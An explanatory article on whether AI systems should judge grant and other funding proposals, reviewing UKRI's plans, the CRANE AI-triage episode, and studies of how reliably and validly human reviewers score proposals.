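# Should AI Systems Allocate Scarce Resources by Judging People's Proposals?

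## How funding by proposal works and what an AI judge would do

Funding by proposal is a way to share out scarce resources, such as research money, telescope nights, computing time or start-up capital. Applicants write a case for receiving the resource before they do the work, and an allocator (a person, panel or organisation) picks the cases that look best. The judges have usually been experts in the applicant's field. Some allocators now give part of the judging to an AI judge, an AI system that scores, ranks or rejects proposals. Most AI judges are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read and write language.

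Whether AI should judge proposals became a practical question for British academics in September 2026. CRANE, a cybersecurity research network, had run a funding call with money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. It used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals before any person read them, Times Higher Education reported in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE promised to reassess every application, according to the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

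UKRI itself is still interested in using AI to assess applications. It wants to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031, while applications are rising. Across 12 funders, they rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* UKRI's plans from October 2026 include a retrospective trial, which will compare what an AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. UKRI will also test having its own staff triage proposals, removing weak ones before full review.

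### From the call to the funding line

A chemist who wants three years of funding for work on battery materials might apply to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's research councils. The council first issues a call, a public notice that sets out what the money is for and how it will judge applications. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) lists the main criteria in two EPSRC calls from 2023: vision, approach, data management, the team's ability to deliver, ethics, and cost. The chemist writes a proposal that addresses the call's criteria and may use generative AI to help draft it, but UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* forbids applicants to generate even a section without human involvement.

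Some funding calls begin with an outline stage, which UKRI's *What happens after you submit your proposal* describes. A panel reads brief summaries and invites the better applicants to submit full proposals. The staff triage now being trialled would add desk rejection, in which the funder's office turns down a proposal without consulting outside experts.

A full proposal then goes to at least three external reviewers, at least one of them nominated by the chemist, according to UKRI's *Introduction to reviewing proposals*. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) cites a personal communication that experts decline nine out of ten of UKRI's requests to review. Those who accept usually have 21 days to write a review and score the proposal from 1 to 6. UKRI defines 6 as "exceptional", 4 as "very good" with minor weaknesses, and 2 as not sufficiently competitive. The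 proposal needs highly supportive comments from at least two reviewers to go further. If it gets them, the chemist sees the anonymous reviews and has 14 days to respond.

A panel of different experts then compares the proposals, which the reviewers considered one at a time. Panellists read the reviews before each giving a "prescore" from 0 to 10. Some panels then drop the low-scoring proposals without discussion. At the meeting, the panel agrees a final score for each remaining proposal and ranks them all, without knowing how many the budget will cover. EPSRC does not let panellists review proposals afresh, so that applicants have had a chance to answer every criticism that affects the decision.

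Last, a UKRI programme manager works out how many of the ranked proposals the budget can cover. The funding line is the rank below which no money is left.

In the four UKRI calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied, the average reviewer score fell between 4.1 and 4.4, which is "very good" on UKRI's scale. Average prescores for the shortlisted proposals fell between 7.6 and 8.2 out of 10. The hard choices are therefore among proposals that experts already rate highly. A judge that can only tell competent work from hopeless work might be useful for triage but nearly useless for choosing which of the strong proposals to fund.

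### Four degrees of delegation

A funder could use AI at any of these stages, and "AI review" can mean very different amounts of delegation:

1. AI helps a reviewer, who still reads the proposal and forms the judgement.
2. AI sorts out weak proposals, and people judge the rest.
3. AI supplies one score among several.
4. AI decides alone.

Funders that refuse to let AI judge proposals often let reviewers use it for other tasks, though they disagree about which ones. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* permits "side tasks", such as checking whether someone has already done the research, as long as the reviewer keeps the confidential application out of the tool. The European Research Council (ERC), in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), also allows background searches and language polishing. It forbids AI summaries that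 replace reading the proposal, even from a model on the reviewer's own computer, because it considers understanding the whole proposal central to the reviewer's task. UKRI's policy, as of July 2026, lets assessors refine their language with AI, but its reviewer guidance from November 2025 forbids this.

Using AI to screen out weak proposals has more support. The Innovation and Research Caucus, in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), a review with advice for UKRI, accepts AI for pre-screening and classifying applications but not for peer review or final funding decisions. But a pre-screening rejection is also a final decision for the applicant who receives it, so it matters whether anyone checks these rejections. According to Science|Business, the la Caixa Foundation in Spain used a specially trained model to screen out about one in six applications to a biomedical call, and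 two human reviewers checked whether those rejections were fair.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model could also replace one of the human reviewers. The model's influence would then depend on the rule for combining scores. With three reviewers, the model would provide a third of the evidence, but if the rule required two highly supportive reviews, a low score from the model would mean that both human reviewers had to be highly supportive.

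CRANE called its tool "triage", but the AI rejected half of the applicants on its own, and those decisions stood at least until the network agreed to start again.

### Reliability, predictive validity and rank correlation

To decide whether any of this is wise, we need to know a judge's reliability and predictive validity. Reliability is how much judges agree when they assess the same proposal. Predictive validity is how well a proposal's score predicts the funded project's results. Researchers often measure both with a rank correlation, a number that shows how similar two rankings are. It ranges from -1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and is around 0 for unrelated ones.

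Suppose two judges rank five proposals from best (1) to worst (5). The allocator funds all five, and years later someone ranks the results.

| Proposal | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rho. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a proposal's two ranks and *n* is the number of proposals. The two judges' ranks differ by 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0 places, so the squares sum to 10 and rho is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. That is respectable agreement, but with money for only two projects, Judge 1 would fund A and B while Judge 2 would fund C and A, so one of the two awards depends on which judge reads the proposals.

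Comparing each judge with the last column measures predictive validity. Judge 1 has a rho of 0.3. Judge 2 has a rho of −0.4, which is worse, on average, than choosing at random. So two judges can agree fairly well even though only one of them predicts the outcomes, and two judges who agreed perfectly could both be wrong. A model that gives a proposal the same score every time it reads it could also be wrong.

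Studies of AI judges tend to measure agreement with experts, as Thelwall and colleagues and *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* both do. High agreement would mean that a model reproduces expert opinion, whether or not that opinion is sound. Thelwall and colleagues acknowledge that no gold standard exists. Experts often disagree sharply, and even the results of funded projects are an imperfect measure, since a sensible vaccine project can fail because of unforeseeable side effects.

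They use ranks instead of raw scores because every model they tested gave higher average scores than the human reviewers did. A judge who scores every proposal one point too high still ranks them correctly, and the ranking determines which proposals fall above the funding line.

### The case for AI judges

The simplest arguments for an AI judge are speed and cost. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial at a funder that receives over 70 letters of interest a year and normally asks generalist reviewers to cut them to about 15. The organisation built a system of AI agents that wrote background analyses of each proposal. A final agent then compared the proposals in pairs, making more than a thousand comparisons, which is more than a human panel would do. A rating method from chess turned the results into a full ranking. The trial took two days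 and cost roughly $200, compared with about $3,000 for the standard process.

Stanford Impact Labs compared its AI's rankings with four years of its own funding decisions, covering more than 200 applications. It found that the AI was as good as the generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals the lab later funded. The test probably favoured the humans, since generalists had helped to choose the shortlists from which the funded proposals came. But the funder was evaluating its own tool, and the test measured agreement with the funder's past choices, so it cannot show whether those choices were right.

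An AI judge would also save time for people outside the funder's office. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* cites an estimate that peer review takes up over $2 billion worth of researchers' time a year in the United States, the United Kingdom and China alone. That figure comes from work on journal reviewing, so it is better evidence of the demands on these experts' time than of the cost of judging grants. An urgent idea can also lose much of its value while it waits for review.

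Another argument for an AI judge is that the same reader would assess every proposal. The chemist's proposal and the next applicant's go to different sets of three reviewers, so a weaker proposal can beat a stronger one if its reviewers are more lenient. Reviewers also tend to be harsher on proposals close to their own field, as Thelwall and colleagues note, which gives an advantage to work that none of the reviewers knows well. A single model applying one set of instructions would remove the luck of which reviewers a proposal gets. But it would also repeat any mistake across the whole pool, so using the same reader helps only if that reader judges proposals well.

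An AI judge could also widen access to funding. A well-connected applicant knows whom to nominate as a reviewer and may know what the panel likes to see. A model has no former students to help or rivals to hold back. Its capacity to read more applications could matter even more than its impartiality. UKRI plans to make more use of "demand management" for popular calls, working with universities to limit the number of applications. If a university has to choose whom to put forward, a researcher with little standing there may never reach an outside judge. A funder that could read every application would have less need for such limits.

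Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, whose argument RoRI summarises, add that funders may have little choice but to use AI, because applicants already use it and a ban would be nearly unenforceable. They urge funders to use it for tasks such as shortlisting applications.

### Other ways to allocate, and where the evidence comes from

There are other alternatives to an AI judge besides human reviewers. An allocator can sell the resource to whoever pays most, as commercial cloud companies do with computing time. It can divide money by a formula based on fixed measures such as student numbers or past quality ratings. It can back people for what they have already done, without judging a plan. It can offer a prize and pay after the work is done, which Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, wants the US National Science Foundation to do more often where it can state a clear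 goal. Or it can hold a lottery, usually after reviewers have decided which proposals qualify. UKRI's environmental research council already does this "where appropriate", according to UKRI's *What happens after you submit your application*. An AI judge should be compared with these methods too, because even a model that matched human reviewers would be a poor purchase if a lottery among the qualified proposals did as well for less money.

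Most of the evidence on this comes from research grants. Public funders run similar calls every year, collect and keep several scores for each proposal, and fund projects that produce publications outsiders can count. Rejected proposals, though, are usually confidential. UKRI made data on up to 2,000 proposals available for tests of AI, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Thelwall and colleagues had to run their models inside a secure UKRI system cut off from the internet.

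Other resources also attract too many applicants, who make a written case in advance and face a cut-off. Britain allocates time on its public AI computers through reviewed proposals, under UKRI's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, and Stanford Impact Labs sees similar problems in procurement offices and at journals. These settings differ mostly in what happens afterwards. An investor can meet the founders, pay in instalments and measure success in money, while a bad award of computing time may waste a few months of machine use. Findings about how judges read and disagree over a text will probably apply to these settings better than findings about how well their scores predict results.

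## How far human reviewers agree with one another

Whether an AI judge would be an improvement depends partly on how consistent human reviewers are. Studies have found everything from no agreement to "good" agreement. Much of the difference comes from which proposals they studied and whether they measured single scores or averages.

These studies usually express reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. It ranges from 0, if scores depend entirely on who is reading, to 1, if every reviewer gives a proposal the same score. It is also the expected correlation between two reviewers who score the same proposals.

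### A finding of no agreement, and a reply

Reviewers agreed least in a mock review of applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of biomedical research. *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes the set-up. Experienced NIH reviewers assessed 25 real applications for cancer research, with the names changed. NIH had funded 16 of these at the first attempt and the other nine only after the applicants revised them. The reviewers saw the original, unsuccessful versions of those nine. They scored each application from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor).

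In 2018 the team published an analysis of the scores that 43 reviewers gave before any discussion. They estimated the scores' reliability at zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.14. The reviewers' written comments did not agree either, and reviewers who listed similar numbers of strengths and weaknesses gave different scores.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, replied that this finding reveals little about whether reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones, because the sample contained no bad ones, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. All 25 applications eventually won funding, which put them in roughly the top 18%. When proposals are this close in quality, ordinary disagreement between reviewers outweighs the differences between them.

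Reliability can fall sharply when reviewers score only the best proposals, even if the reviewers are just as skilled. Suppose ten proposals have true merits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points, and a reviewer's score typically misses the true merit by 4 points. The variance of the merits is 8.25 and the variance of the errors is 4², or 16, so reliability is 8.25 / (8.25 + 16), or 0.34. Among the three best proposals, with merits of 8, 9 and 10, the variance of the merits is only 0.67, so reliability falls to 0.67 / (0.67 + 16), or 0.04.

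Erosheva and colleagues then examined real scores for 2,076 NIH applications and for 72 proposals that the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) had reviewed. Both sets included strong and weak proposals. A single reviewer's reliability was 0.34 at NIH and 0.37 at AIBS. When the researchers dropped the weaker proposals and kept less than about 70% of the pool, the reliability estimates fell to zero. When they dropped the stronger ones instead, the estimates stayed above zero until less than about 45% of the pool remained. So these reviewers agreed more about which proposals were weak than about how to order the strong ones, which supports using their scores for triage more than for decisions near the funding line.

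The demonstration probably exaggerates what happened in the mock review, though. Erosheva and colleagues picked the "top" proposals using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which guarantees that the selected proposals have similar average scores. In the mock review, different reviewers had selected the proposals, and had done so imperfectly, so more real variation in quality should have remained.

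For *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals. NIH eventually funded all of them, half only after revision, so the sample had a restricted range. Erosheva and colleagues show that a reliability estimate based on two or three reviewers per proposal can be exactly zero by chance, but here each proposal had about 26 reviewers. The study found that reliability was low but above zero. It was 0.2 for the average of three reviewers, which implies about 0.08 for one.

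Reviewers agreed most about the applicants themselves. Forscher and colleagues suggest this is because counting publications and past grants is easier than judging an idea. They add that such shortcuts can be reliable without being valid. This applies equally to a model that has learned to count the same things.

None of this shows how well reviewers could separate excellent proposals from very good ones if that were their only task. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, a short companion paper, the same three statisticians and philosophers accept that the question matters when a funder supports fewer than 10% of applicants. But they argue that NIH scores cannot show this, because NIH asks its reviewers to score against the whole range of possible applications rather than compare only the best.

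### What large sets of real reviews show

Bigger datasets from working funders mostly put the reliability of a single reviewer at around 0.2. Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond (2003), in *A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals*, analysed about 10,000 ratings of proposals to the Australian Research Council and found a reliability of 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 in science. The council had already removed the weakest proposals, and the narrower range of quality probably lowered both figures somewhat. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, found a reliability of 0.26 for 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, where the range was not restricted in this way.

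In *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, Jerrim and de Vries (2020) analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals to Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. Only 17% of the variation in scores came from differences between proposals, while the other 83% came from differences between reviewers of the same proposal.

Applicants had nominated some of the ESRC's reviewers. These reviewers gave the top grade 59% of the time, against 17% for independent reviewers, and the two groups' scores had a correlation of just 0.07. Yet proposals with equal scores had the same chance of funding whether or not one of the scores came from a nominated reviewer. Using an AI judge would at least remove this source of bias, since applicants would not choose it.

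The largest dataset also offers the best clues about the sources of disagreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers' stable tendencies, such as always scoring harshly, accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between applications accounted for another 24.1%, because some proposals divide reviewers more than others. The largest part, 55.2%, was residual, meaning that neither the reviewer's general habits nor the application explained it. It could include the effects of a hurried reading or a reviewer's dislike of a particular method.

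These figures weaken the argument that a single AI judge would help by being equally strict with everyone, because individual reviewers' consistent strictness or leniency seems to explain only a small part of their disagreement.

Hesselberg and colleagues also suggest that training reviewers will not help much. They expect more from clearer criteria and more structured review forms, though still only small gains. An earlier randomised trial supports their doubts about training. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) gave 42 reviewers at a Norwegian foundation either general feedback on the previous call or detailed reports on their own reviewing. Agreement did not improve and remained very low.

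Funders may not want to remove all disagreement. Erosheva and colleagues note that funders sometimes choose reviewers for their different expertise, which can lower agreement but improve decisions. A statistician might mark down a clinical trial for having too few patients while a doctor praises the question it asks. Both could be right, and the funder learns more from them than from two statisticians who agree.

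### Why averages look more reliable

Funders rarely rely on one reviewer. When they average several scores, some of the reviewers' errors cancel out, while the proposal's merit stays in every score. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one reviewer and *k* is the number of reviewers. If *r* is 0.2, four reviewers have a combined reliability of 0.8 / 1.6, or 0.5. Reaching 0.8 takes sixteen reviewers (3.2 / 4). Each extra reviewer helps less than the last, and reviewers are scarce. If experts decline nine out of ten requests, as they reportedly do at UKRI, a funder would have to invite about 160 people to get sixteen reviews of one proposal.

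The table applies the formula to the studies above.

| Scores | Proposals | One reviewer | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, eventually funded proposals only (Forscher and colleagues) | 48 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| ESRC (Jerrim and de Vries) | 4,144 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Australia, science (Jayasinghe and colleagues) | 1,644 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Australia, social sciences and humanities (Jayasinghe and colleagues) | 687 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
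| Austria (Mutz and colleagues) | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| NIH, full range (Erosheva and colleagues) | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| AIBS, full range (Erosheva and colleagues) | 72 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Papers sometimes seem to contradict each other because one reports the reliability of a single reviewer's score and another the reliability of several reviewers' averaged scores. Erosheva and colleagues call reviewer agreement at NIH "good" based on the averaged figure of 0.61. The rule of thumb they use, which comes from psychological testing, would rate the single-reviewer figure of 0.34 "poor". Hesselberg and colleagues report average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65 across the Norwegian funders. That range would be in line with the right-hand column if it describes averaged scores, and unusually high if it describes single ones.

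The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. Sixteen runs of the same LLM would share any blind spots the model has, so averaging their scores would help less than averaging the scores of sixteen people.

Low reliability also limits how closely any judge can match human scores. Suppose each reviewer's score is a shared opinion plus random noise. A judge that knew the shared opinion perfectly would still have a correlation of only √*r* with one reviewer's scores, or about 0.45 when *r* is 0.2. Its correlation with the average of three reviewers' scores would be about 0.65. A modest correlation between a model and a reviewer may therefore be due as much to noise in the reviewer's scores as to the model's errors.

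### Would another panel fund the same projects?

Reliability figures do not directly show how many applicants would get a different decision from different judges. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, tried to estimate this from the scores that panel members gave 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in 2009, of which the council funded 620. For each proposal, the researchers repeatedly resampled the panel members' scores at random, so that some members counted twice and others not at all, then checked whether the proposal stayed on the same side of the funding line.

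9% of the proposals always won funding, and 61% never did. The remaining 29% won in some draws and lost in others. This group included 365 (59%) of the 620 proposals that the council had actually funded and 423 that it had rejected.

A single redraw would reverse far fewer than 59% of the awards, because a proposal counted as "sometimes funded" even if it crossed the funding line only rarely. But all the scores came from people who had heard the same discussion in the same room, so a panel of entirely new people might have differed more.

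Two experiments compared decisions made by different groups of reviewers. In an early American one, described by Jerrim and de Vries, new reviewers assessed 150 applications to the National Science Foundation, half of which had been funded. About a quarter of the decisions would have changed, compared with half if the decisions had been made at random. Later, Australia's medical research council secretly sent 60 applications for early-career funding to two panels each. The panels made the same decision on 83% of them, but most of these were rejections. Both panels funded 23% of the applicants and only one panel funded another 17%, so about four in ten of the applicants funded by at least one panel were rejected by the other.

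A single unlucky review can greatly reduce a proposal's chance of funding. Jerrim and de Vries compared ESRC proposals that had two strong independent reviews and differed in the third. If the third was a strong review from a nominated reviewer, the proposal had a 54% chance of funding. If it was a weak review from an independent one, the chance was 27%. Some proposals in the second group may have been worse, but with so little agreement between reviewers, many probably just got a reviewer who rated them lower than another would have.

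### Does discussion help?

Panels meet partly to resolve such disagreements, and their members seem to agree more after discussion. Pier and colleagues divided their mock reviewers into four panels, three meeting in person and one by video. Three reviewers scored each application in advance, and each panel discussed the better half of its applications. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Within panels, it averaged 0.09 before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.55 among the assigned reviewers and 0.67 across the whole panel.

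Part of that increase comes from the rules. After the discussion, the assigned reviewers announce their final scores, and the other members are expected to stay within the range of those scores or say openly that they are scoring outside it.

Agreement between the panels, by contrast, fell from 0.23 for the average scores before discussion to 0.10 for the assigned reviewers' final scores and −0.05 for the final panel scores. The sample is small, since only 12 applications were discussed in more than one panel. Still, if the meetings had been helping reviewers find each application's true merit, the panels' scores should have moved closer together.

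The recordings suggest why the panels disagreed. Reviewers often challenged one another about what a score meant, and each panel worked out its own answer. In one meeting, all three assigned reviewers gave an application a 4. The chair said this was a very good score given their serious concerns, another member agreed, and all three changed to a 5, the worse score. A different panel gave the same application a 3.

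Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which both assessed the same 65 real applications to the Academy of Finland. Discussion did not make the scores more reliable in this experiment either.

Meetings barely changed the scores in the European Union's Marie Curie funding programme. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, examined 24,897 proposals that three people had scored separately before agreeing on a consensus score. The consensus stayed very close to the average of the three original scores, even when the reviewers had disagreed. Individual scores typically differed from that average by about 5 points out of 100, which the researchers call good agreement. But if most proposals score within a few points of one another, 5 points is enough to move one across the funding line.

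## Whether a good proposal predicts a good project

Reviewers could all agree and still pick the wrong projects. Researchers test their choices by comparing proposals' scores with what the funded projects later produced, usually measured in publications and citations. The largest comparison found that projects with better scores tended to produce better results. That finding is compatible with a re-analysis of the same data, which concluded that the scores barely help a funder choose among strong proposals.

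### What NIH's grants produced

Li and Agha (2015) followed 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 (the paper appears with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*). NIH turns panel scores into percentiles, and lower is better, so a proposal at the 5th percentile ranks in the top 5% of those its committee reviewed. A score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 19% fewer citations and 15% fewer publications.

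Reviewers might produce this pattern just by favouring eminent scientists, whose work other researchers would cite anyway. So Li and Agha compared grants from the same committee and year, and adjusted for the applicants' past publications, earlier grants, degrees and institutions. Grants with scores 10 points worse still had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers seem to have learned something from the applications that they could not have learned from the applicants' records alone.

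The link between scores and results was strongest among the best-scoring grants. Grants near the top percentile produced about twice as many of the most-cited 0.1% of papers as grants at the 10th percentile. There was almost no difference between grants at the 20th and 30th percentiles.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) re-analysed the 102,740 grants with scores at the 20th percentile or better. NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores, so this is the range in which reviewers must make hard choices. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.09. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the scores would put them in the right order 54% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Only grants at the 2nd percentile or better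 clearly stood out from the rest. Of the grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

The two papers emphasise different features of the same data. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, each percentile point of advantage was associated with about 10 more citations, so a 10-point advantage was associated with nearly 100 more. But an individual grant's citation count typically differed by about 600 from the number its score predicted. A funder that supports thousands of projects can benefit from the average difference, but the score is a very poor predictor of how any one project will turn out.

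Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify only the top 20% of proposals, leaving the funder to choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities. Their own figures imply that if NIH could fund only half of that group, picking the better-scored half would improve the average score by about 5 percentile points compared with a lottery. That corresponds to roughly 48 extra citations per grant, while the average grant in Li and Agha's full sample received 291. Better scores may not explain all of the extra citations, because citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH became more selective, so later grants had both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year, and still found that grants with better scores received more citations.

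Some studies report much stronger correlations because they average results across projects, which hides the differences between them. Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, studied 227 funded projects that AIBS, their own organisation, had reviewed. They grouped projects with identical scores and found that the scores explained 44% of the variation in the groups' average citations. That figure is a poor guide to how well scores predict a single project's citations, because citations varied widely within each group.

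### The missing results of rejected projects

Nearly all of this evidence comes from proposals that were funded. A rejected project may never happen, or may go ahead later in a different form with other funding. Comparing it with a funded project would measure the effect of the money as well as the reviewers' judgement.

Looking only at winners can make a good test seem poor, for the same reason that agreement falls when reviewers score only strong proposals. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives an example from pilot selection. Applicants' scores on a screening test correlated with success in training at 0.64, but at only 0.18 among the top-scoring 13%.

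Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that manages most of its reviews, add that the funded project often differs from the one that reviewers scored. NIH staff negotiate with applicants, cut budgets and have weak experiments fixed or dropped, and they make bigger changes to proposals with worse scores. By improving the weaker projects, helpful criticism can make the original score look less predictive. Staff also fund about 15% of projects out of score order, choosing ones they think reviewers underrated.

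They also object to citations as a measure of success, since exaggerated or invalid findings often attract more of them. These objections apply to Li and Agha's favourable result as well as the unfavourable ones. They argue that a proper test would fund projects chosen at random from the whole range of applications, with each carried out as proposed. Lotteries partly meet this standard, since they choose at random but only among qualified proposals. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, uses a lottery in New Zealand to compare researchers who won funding with those who did not.

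In 2009, the US government's economic stimulus gave NIH enough extra money to fund thousands of proposals that had narrowly missed out, which let researchers see how rejected proposals would turn out. Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, found that these projects' publications had 13.8% less citation impact per dollar than those of regular winners, though the projects were no more likely to produce nothing. So NIH's original choices were somewhat better than its near-misses. But the difference almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for features such as team size and recent grant money, so a funder might have made similar choices without judging the ideas. The study also leaves out the many proposals that reviewers had rated much lower.

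*The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) tracked the teams behind 1,263 proposals to New Zealand's Marsden Fund, including the 59% that the fund rejected. The panels' rankings did not systematically predict the teams' later publications or citations. But before ranking these proposals, the panels had rejected most applicants based on a one-page outline, and the researchers counted everything the teams published, whether or not it came from the proposed project.

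A rejection can also change what people do next. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant. Those who missed were more likely to leave the NIH system for good. Among those who stayed, 16.1% of papers published in the next five years were in the most-cited 5% of their field, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. The rejected scientists may have changed their plans or worked harder, so this difference does not show that the NIH chose the wrong projects.

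The clearest evidence about rejected applicants comes from start-up funding. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone studied a Nigerian competition that gave winners an average of almost $50,000 each. Trained judges spent 30 to 45 minutes on each business plan. Three years later, researchers surveyed winners and losers, and analysed the two groups separately so that the prize money would not distort the results.

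The judges' scores did not predict survival, employment, sales or profits among the losing firms. They weakly predicted employment among the winners, but not after accounting for grant size. The losers' scores ranged from 2 to 73 out of 100, so a narrow range of scores cannot easily explain these results. However, the competition had screened out most applicants before they wrote full plans.

McKenzie and Sansone also tried machine learning, with 566 possible predictors from application forms and surveys. It did little better than simple models based on a few characteristics such as age, gender and ability. Even the best models identified only about a fifth of the firms that ended up in the top tenth. The researchers did not have the text of the plans, so an LLM that read them might do better. But the result suggests that much of a new firm's success may be unpredictable from anything an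 applicant can submit.

### Judging applicants without their proposals

If proposals help panels find better projects, reading them should at least change the panels' judgements. The Dutch Research Council tested this in a 2018 competition for early-career awards of €800,000 in the social sciences and humanities (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024, *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?*).

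The council's 58 regular panellists assessed 182 applications as usual, and only their scores affected funding. The council also recruited 41 "shadow" panellists to assess the same applications. Twenty of them, chosen at random, received the applicants' CVs and full proposals, while the other 21 received the CVs and a one-paragraph summary of each project instead of the proposal. The researchers then measured how often a shadow panellist and a regular panellist preferred the same application from a pair.

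Shadow panellists who had the full proposals agreed with the regular panellists 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% for those without them. This difference of 3.7 percentage points was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.43). Random scoring would give 50% agreement. The two groups' scores also differed from the regular panellists' scores by about the same amount.

The evidence is too weak to support Simsek and colleagues' conclusion that funders could expect similar choices at this stage if they used only CVs and summaries. Even with the full proposals, agreement was so close to chance that it could not have fallen much without them. It was 8.9 points above chance with the proposals and 5.2 points without them, so the best estimate is that the proposals accounted for about 40% of the agreement above chance. With 41 shadow panellists, the experiment was too small to distinguish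 an effect of that size from no effect.

The shadow panellists may also have taken less care because their scores did not count, although the researchers found no systematic differences between their scores and the regular panellists'. The summary may have given the shadow panellists most of the information they needed. The experiment covered only the first round of a competition for individual researchers, where the CV counted for 40% of the score. A full proposal could matter more for a large collaborative project, or once outside specialists review it.

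Still, the result weakens the case for asking for long proposals. When both panellists had read the full text and scored only the quality of the proposed research, they agreed on the better proposal just 53.4% of the time. An AI judge trained on such scores would have very little consistent judgement of the research to learn from.

### Ideas scored before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) came closer to the test that Lindner and Nakamura wanted. They took research ideas that experts had already scored and randomly assigned them to 43 researchers, who carried them out regardless of the scores. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas and an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 24. All were about ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and could change experimental details but not the central method.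 New reviewers then scored the finished papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

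The AI's ideas scored higher than people's on every measure before anyone carried them out, and lower on every measure afterwards. The final differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores was significant throughout.

The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. When they judged ideas, many assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would deserve publication if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the results had improved, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Reviewers had given some AI ideas credit for ambitious plans, such as recruiting native speakers of several languages to check results. The researchers replaced these plans with cheaper automatic checks, but leaving out the six ideas with such changes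 did not alter the conclusions.

Scores before and after the work were almost unrelated. For the overall score, the correlation was 0.16 among human ideas and −0.09 among AI ideas. These estimates are very imprecise, since a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce 0.16 in a sample of 19. Noise in both sets of reviews would also push the correlations towards zero. The AI ideas came from an old model, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. It is better evidence that expert judges can systematically overrate one kind of proposal.

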